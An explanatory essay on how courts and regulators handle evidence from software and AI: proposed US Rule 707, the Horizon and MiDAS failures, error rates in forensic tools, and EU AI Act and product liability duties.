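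The rule against hearsay generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people said outside court, but it applies only to statements by people, so it does not cover machine output either. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed prosecutors to use a Google Earth image whose automatically placed pin showed that an arrest had happened north of the Mexican border, because the "statement" came from the program rather than a person.

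In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin warns that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit. An expert who relied on ChatGPT would have to show that it was reliable for that purpose. An officer who offers no expertise may face a less demanding test, even though the evidence is weaker.

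### The text of proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers, is responsible for drafting a remedy. It uses the example of a witness who presents a face recognition result but only pressed the button and has no idea how the system works. The committee approved a draft Rule 707 for public comment in May 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026 after receiving the comments.

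| | Draft published in August 2025 | Draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness | The same, but only for products of artificial intelligence |
| What the party must show | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out |
| Whether an expert must explain the system | Not specified | Ordinarily yes, with exceptions |
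| Warning to the other side | Not specified | Reasonable notice |
| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof |

The explanatory note to the later draft says that a party could do without an expert if it had other good evidence, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. If nobody can explain how a system works, a low error rate could also make up for that, although an expert would then have to describe how the developer trained it. This is a reasonable way to treat neural networks, whose inner workings are often obscure, because anyone with enough cases where the truth is known can count their mistakes.

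Under the note, judges should also consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether independent evaluators had access to the system, and whether somebody can reproduce or audit the output. Evidence that passes Rule 702 or 707 would automatically be authentic under Rule 901(b)(9), but authentication alone would not show that evidence is reliable enough to admit.

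The rewritten rule would probably not cover a system like Horizon. The rule defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, and a program that adds up a branch's takings does not obviously do any of these. Limiting the rule to AI addresses the complaint that the first draft was too broad, but it also excludes ordinary software, which caused the largest known miscarriage of justice from computer evidence.

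### Objections and delay

The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, and witnesses spoke at two hearings in January 2026. The most common complaint was about the words "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, pointed out that the phrase, taken literally, covers a computer printout.

Others rejected the comparison with experts. A past chair of the Florida Bar's business law section argued, in a personal comment on the website of the law firm Becker (2026), that the proposed rule starts from a false premise because AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. That description is right, but it does not make the premise false. A jury uses a face recognition program's output in the same way as an examiner's opinion and needs the same information about how often the program is wrong.

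The American Bar Association called the proposed Rule 707 redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Judges can already exclude evidence that is more misleading than useful, but the opposing party must normally show that it is. Rule 707 would instead require the party offering machine output to show that it is reliable. This difference can decide the case when only one side has the records.

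Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a few saw nothing to fix so far and wanted the committee to wait until AI had developed further. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Published decisions cannot settle how common this is, because they probably exclude cases in which nobody objected or the defendant pleaded guilty.

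On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before sending the new draft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the earliest the rule could take effect was more than three years away.

The committee met again in Boston on 15 October. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes the meeting's purpose as deciding whether Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes (convincing fabricated recordings) are necessary, and how to make them workable if they are. The opening panel was about deepfakes. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future.

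Under the deepfake draft, Rule 901(c), a party who calls a recording fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that somebody had fabricated it with AI. The side offering the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The English presumption is supposed to move the burden in two similar steps. The draft also has a similar weakness, because the side offering the recording may hold the original file and its editing history.

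One reason for waiting was that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed said a party in their court had challenged a recording as a deepfake. Brinsa objects that such a survey counts only the fakes that somebody noticed and disputed. He describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. The committee learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in the survey, and nobody has established whether AI produced the recordings. The objection is sound, but one case is not enough to estimate how many others there are.

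No version of Rule 707 is in force. Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive" public comment, which is true of the published draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. The senior committee that would have to approve a new draft next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

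Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The officer could then repeat what ChatGPT had concluded only if an existing exception applied. The advisory committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's proposal would still deal with the chatbot example. It might do less about routine systems, because the exception for business records admits their output unless the opponent shows a lack of trustworthiness, so a defendant in Misra's position would again have to find the fault herself.

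### Is the presumption worth keeping?

The best argument for a presumption is that most computer records are right and nobody disputes them. Courts rely on phone bills, bank statements and time stamps every day. If prosecutors had to call an engineer for each one, trials would take longer and cost more, and defendants could cause delays by disputing records they knew were accurate. The UK government notes that computer evidence is common in fraud and sexual offence cases, and in driving offences, which courts handle in large numbers.

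The records that end up in court can be much less accurate than a system's records as a whole. Suppose an accounting system serves 10,000 branches that each close their accounts once a month, making 120,000 accounts a year. A bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000, or 12 a year, and theft causes real shortfalls in another 24. The bug leaves 99.99% of accounts unaffected. But if the system's owner prosecutes the branch manager over every unexplained shortfall, and the managers committed all the real thefts, a third of the defendants are innocent.

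In the 2019 lawsuit, the Post Office's expert spread the effects of the known bugs over about three million monthly branch accounts and concluded that they were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. He overlooked that sub-postmasters who sue over unexplained shortfalls are not a random sample, so false shortfalls are bound to be more common among them. The judge rejected his calculation.

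The argument from cost is also weaker than it seems, because many cases depend on the same system and can share the cost of one review. If an independent review of Horizon's fault records had cost £200,000, that would have been less than £300 for each of the Post Office's 700 or so prosecutions. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon.

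The English presumption that a computer worked at the relevant time is harder to defend when systems change. The computer's owner may have replaced the software by the time of a trial. With commercial language models, the supplier may have altered or withdrawn the version that produced the evidence, and even the same version may give different answers to the same question. A New York judge faced this problem in 2024 in *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a family trust. An expert witness had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his estimate of the trust's losses, but could not recall what he had typed or explain how the program worked. The court asked Copilot the same question about an investment's value on three computers and got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000.

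The differences were small and might not matter to an investor, but they show that a single printout from such a system is one of a range of possible answers. A court can find out how wide that range is only if someone recorded the version, the settings and the exact question.

### Disclosure before the presumption applies

A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a compromise to the British government in 2020. Mason, a co-author, wants the government to adopt it. A party that wants to rely on evidence from a computer system would first disclose how it managed the system, including known bugs, reported faults, software changes and audit results. If these records give no reason for doubt, the court can admit the evidence without further proof. If they are missing or reveal a relevant problem, the party would have to prove that the system was reliable.

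This would keep most of the savings of the presumption, since a well-run organisation already has such records and can use the same file in every case. It would also have removed the circularity in the Horizon trials, because the defence would have seen the list of bugs before having to name one. The burden falls on the party that can carry it most easily, since a company can search its own error log in an afternoon, while an outsider may be unable to reconstruct that log at all.

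In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a defendant's lawyers were entitled to information about the face recognition search that had identified him. Police in New Jersey were looking for an armed robber, and the state's own face search had found no match. They sent the pictures to the New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. The information his lawyers could obtain included the software's error rates, the other candidates it returned and any edits to the photograph, all of which help show how reliable the match was.

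Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court dealt with this by giving the defence access to a DNA analysis program's code under a confidentiality order. Code reveals less about a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. A defendant would usually learn more from the system's test results and fault reports, and most from running it on cases with known answers.

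Disclosure covers only faults that somebody has found and recorded, and the previous section showed that a clean record is weak evidence when few people check. An organisation might also keep fewer records to have less to disclose, so the second stage has to treat missing records as a reason to demand proof. The relevant files may also belong to another organisation, as when the Post Office depended on Fujitsu for Horizon's logs. A police force that uses a commercial model has no automatic right to the developer's test results, but it could ask for access in its contract before using the model for evidence.

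Lawmakers can also require people to keep the records. Some American police departments use AI to draft reports from body camera audio. A California law passed in 2025 requires departments in the state to keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report, so a defence lawyer can find out which words came from the program and which from the officer.

### The error rate for the case at hand

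Even a carefully measured error rate can mislead a court if the tests were easier than the case. In its note to the May 2026 draft, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules therefore asks whether anyone has validated the system "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand".

In an invented example, police suspect a man because of other evidence, which puts the odds that he is the person in a security camera picture at 1 to 10. Software then compares his photograph with the picture and reports a match. The match multiplies those odds by the chance of a match if he is that person, divided by the chance of a match if he is not.

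| | Sharp pictures | Blurred pictures | All test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if he is the person | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |
| Chance of a match if he is not | 0.1% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Probability that he is the person, before the match | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Probability that he is the person, after the match | 99% | 50% | 92% |

The last column assumes that nine in ten of the test pictures were sharp. A vendor could truthfully tell the court that the software has a false match rate of 0.8%, and a jury might reasonably conclude that the police almost certainly had the right man. But if the picture in the case is blurred, the odds that they did are even. The table also shows that a court needs both the true match rate and the false match rate, because a match is informative only to the extent that it is more likely for the right person than for the wrong one.

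American courts have already disagreed about whether to admit the output of DNA software. One such program, STRmix, estimates how much more likely a DNA mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if they did not. In 2016 a council of scientists advising President Obama found that published tests supported such programs for mixtures of up to three people, if the suspect had supplied at least 20% of the DNA. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, STRmix attributed only 7% of the DNA on a gun to the suspect. A judge in Michigan excluded the result in 2019, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2021, partly because it found other validation studies persuasive.

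The two courts considered the same program and the same gun but disagreed about which tests were close enough to the case. Judges will often have to decide this because no study matches a case exactly. For some systems, the parties could reduce the uncertainty by running their own test. With the blurred picture, for instance, they could film volunteers with the same camera in the same light and count how often the software matches each of them to the wrong photograph.

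## Duties to measure errors and liability for them

A court considers an automated system's error rate only if somebody brings a case, and many people who receive a wrong decision from one never do. Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, and most of the accusations were wrong. The agency had stopped using the software this way before anyone published a count of its errors.

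The European Union (EU) has since passed the AI Act, which will require makers of high-risk systems to measure and declare the systems' accuracy, but not until December 2027 or later. It has also passed new product liability rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026. These will let injured people obtain a maker's records, and courts must presume a defect if the maker withholds them.

### How Michigan's software found fraud

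In October 2013 Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that people claimed. If the two did not match, it sent the person a questionnaire with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days on paper, and it treated silence as intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from people who indicated that they had not given false information on purpose. The program could not judge intent. If nobody appealed within 30 days, it issued a demand for the benefits and a penalty of two to four times the amount. The agency could then take people's tax refunds and part of their wages.

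Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire that appeared in her online account ten months after her benefits ended. The agency demanded $34,475 from her, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted sometimes deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

Many of the mismatches came from averaging. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Spread over all 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming benefits.

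### What the reviews counted

The first review, in 2016, reversed 20,965 of the 22,427 findings it covered, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published a fuller count in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

| | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
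|---|---|---|
| First review, computer decisions | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, computer decisions | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, cases passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review, all cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

These figures measure the share of accusations that were wrong. They do not measure how much real fraud MiDAS missed or how often it erred across all benefit claims.

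Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. A review that checked only for overpayment would have found far fewer errors. Reversal did not always establish innocence. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals to wage averaging in an interim count of cases with staff involvement. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. But an agency needs evidence of fraud to impose a penalty for it, so counting these findings as errors was right.

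The lower error rate for cases that went to an investigator does not show that human checking removed half of the errors, because those cases may have differed from the others. Staff also applied the same decision rules as the program, including one that treated silence as fraud, and they could not discover its error by following it.

The final review left out 4,955 cases that people had already appealed, about 7% of the total. This low share does not show that the fraud findings were accurate, because many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed. Only 8% of the findings that people did appeal were upheld, according to a February 2016 state audit described in Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

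The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, and finished counting the errors two years later. It could have found the problem much sooner. If the final 85% error rate held from the start, an investigator who checked 20 random automatic findings in the first month would have found about 17 wrong.

### How the litigation ended

In 2017 the agency settled a first federal lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection and review its findings. In a second federal case, *Cahoo*, only four plaintiffs remained by 2023, and an appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown that the supervisors breached clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

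A case in the state courts did lead to compensation. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs could claim money from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, after nearly nine years of litigation. About 3,200 people were to share the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of about $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency's own review had involved 49,910 people, and the agency was separately refunding more than $20.8 million.

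The federal court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it ran on rules that people had written. Anyone who read those rules could have seen that the system treated failing to reply as fraud. A learned system has no readable rules, so finding a similar fault may require testing it on cases with known answers. Those answers have to be independent of the system's own past decisions. If Michigan had trained a model on MiDAS's past findings, the model would have learned to flag people who did not reply, and it would have scored well on a test drawn from the same findings.

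Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The ban keeps a person involved but does not require anyone to measure how often the findings are wrong.

### Accuracy and monitoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers to measure the accuracy of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that form a safety component of a medical device. Under Article 15, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life. The maker must state in the instructions the level of accuracy and the metric used. If the system continues to learn after release, the maker must also limit feedback loops. Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.

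These duties would probably not have applied to MiDAS. The Act lists decisions about public benefits as high-risk, but its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The proposed American Rule 707 has a similar gap.

The accuracy requirements are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. The amendment did not postpone Article 72, but makers have little to monitor under it until the rules defining high-risk systems and their required accuracy apply.

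Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and makers may keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A change in design is a poor test of whether a system needs attention. For example, a hiring program released in November 2027 could become much less accurate as job applications change and remain exempt.

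### What a declared accuracy leaves open

Article 15 sets no general numerical limit on error rates. This is sensible, since a rate that is tolerable for sorting job applications might be intolerable for detecting tumours. But it gives makers a good deal of freedom to choose what they report.

A hypothetical fraud detector checks one million benefit claims, catches every real fraud, and makes 40,000 accusations, 34,000 of them false. Its maker can truthfully declare an accuracy of 96.6%, although 85% of its accusations are wrong. Declaring the measure along with the figure helps only if the buyer understands how much the choice of measure matters.

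It is also unclear whose conditions the figure should describe. An office that handles more complicated cases than the maker's test set contains will probably see a higher error rate than the declared one. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring instructions to include known and foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy. A separate figure for each kind of case would be more useful, because the office could work out its own rate.

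Monitoring under Article 72 could reveal the difference, but the maker relies partly on data that its customers might not provide. The 2026 amendment also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not negligent. It replaces a 1985 law with the same rule and explicitly includes software, whether it runs on the buyer's device or over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 law continues to apply to earlier ones.

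Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

An error makes a product defective only if it means the product lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers remain responsible after the sale for as long as they control the software, so they can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

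The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used solely for professional purposes, and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will therefore be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses a customer's money. The people MiDAS accused could not have used such a law to recover their penalties.

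### A claimant who cannot see inside the system

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For example, a woman with diabetes might follow an AI app's advice on how much insulin to take and end up in hospital with dangerously low blood sugar. She might have a screenshot of the recommended dose and a doctor's opinion that it was too high, but be unable to examine the model or its test results.

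Her evidence makes the claim plausible, which is enough for a court to order the company to disclose relevant records. These might include the app's log for that day, its test results and complaints from other users. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees the files. According to the preamble of the European Union directive, it can also order the company to compile new documents from existing evidence. The court may therefore be able to make the company count the errors in its logs if it has never done so.

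What happens next depends on the records:

- **The company withholds them.** The court must presume that the app was defective. Low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin, so the court would probably presume the causal link too.
- **The records show that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm.** The court must again presume a defect.
- **The company discloses everything, but nobody can explain the dose.** If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works.

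Error rates could help her in the last case. If the records show 30 such emergencies a year per 100,000 users, compared with 10 per 100,000 among similar patients who calculate their doses in the usual way, about 20 of the 30 would not have happened without the app. There is therefore a two-in-three chance that the app caused hers. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps by showing that she had entered the wrong weight.

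In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's highest court held that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty (Mondaq's *Defective by Design*). To use this argument against an AI system, a claimant needs measurements of the system's failure rate and of a normal rate to compare it with.

### When it pays not to know

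A law that penalises only known errors can discourage companies from looking for them. In an invented example, 100 people each claim €50,000 from a company whose system caused the harm in 20 of the cases. Good records would settle every claim correctly, and the company would owe those 20 people €1 million in total. Without records, only two of the 20 could prove their case, and the company would owe them €100,000.

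| | Company keeps records | Company keeps no records |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants must prove the defect | €1 million | €100,000 |
| Court presumes a defect if records are missing | €1 million | €5 million |

Keeping records costs the company €900,000 under the first rule and saves it €4 million under the second. The drawback of the second rule is that a company without records also pays the 80 people it did not harm.

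The directive lies between the two. It requires companies to disclose only evidence they have, so a company that kept no records does not breach that duty. However, the court will presume a product defective if the law required it to keep logs and it could not. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but that duty is among those postponed to 2027 and 2028. Until then, the presumption will be weaker against companies that keep few records, unless another law requires their products to keep logs.

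Other parts of the directive give companies less reason to stay ignorant of defects. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, but what the company itself knew is irrelevant. Companies that fix problems also get some protection, because a court cannot find an earlier version defective solely because the company later updated it.

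The AI Act is weaker on this point. When one company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the original maker may have to pass on "known limitations and failure modes", but a maker that has done little testing will know of few. Article 72 is meant to prevent this by requiring makers to collect data actively, but its effect will depend on whether regulators check how thoroughly they do so.

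Michigan had a financial incentive not to look for errors. The state fund that received penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). This does not prove that officials wanted false findings, but the people who paid for the errors could not count them.

### Objections from industry

Companies' main complaint about the AI Act was that they could not tell how to comply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that this legal uncertainty arose because the technical standards for testing high-risk systems were not ready. The EU agreed and added that keeping the original dates risked increasing costs significantly.

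The complaint is fair, because a company that declares 96% accuracy cannot know whether that is "appropriate" if no standard describes how to measure accuracy. But missing standards are a better reason to delay judging the figures than to delay collecting them. A company could record its errors now and decide later how to report them.

Liability is also uncertain, because courts will have to decide case by case what counts as a "likely" defect or an "excessive" difficulty. This is hardest on small firms, which have less money for lawyers and insurance. Januschewsky, who is about to release his own app, thinks the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act to small software businesses. The directive allows a manufacturer that uses a small supplier's software to agree not to pass on the cost of a claim to the supplier, but the injured person can still sue the supplier.

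The EU also withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence laws. Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Product liability law will soon cover AI that injures people. The case for another law is stronger for people who lose money or a job because of an AI system's error, since the new directive gives them no claim.
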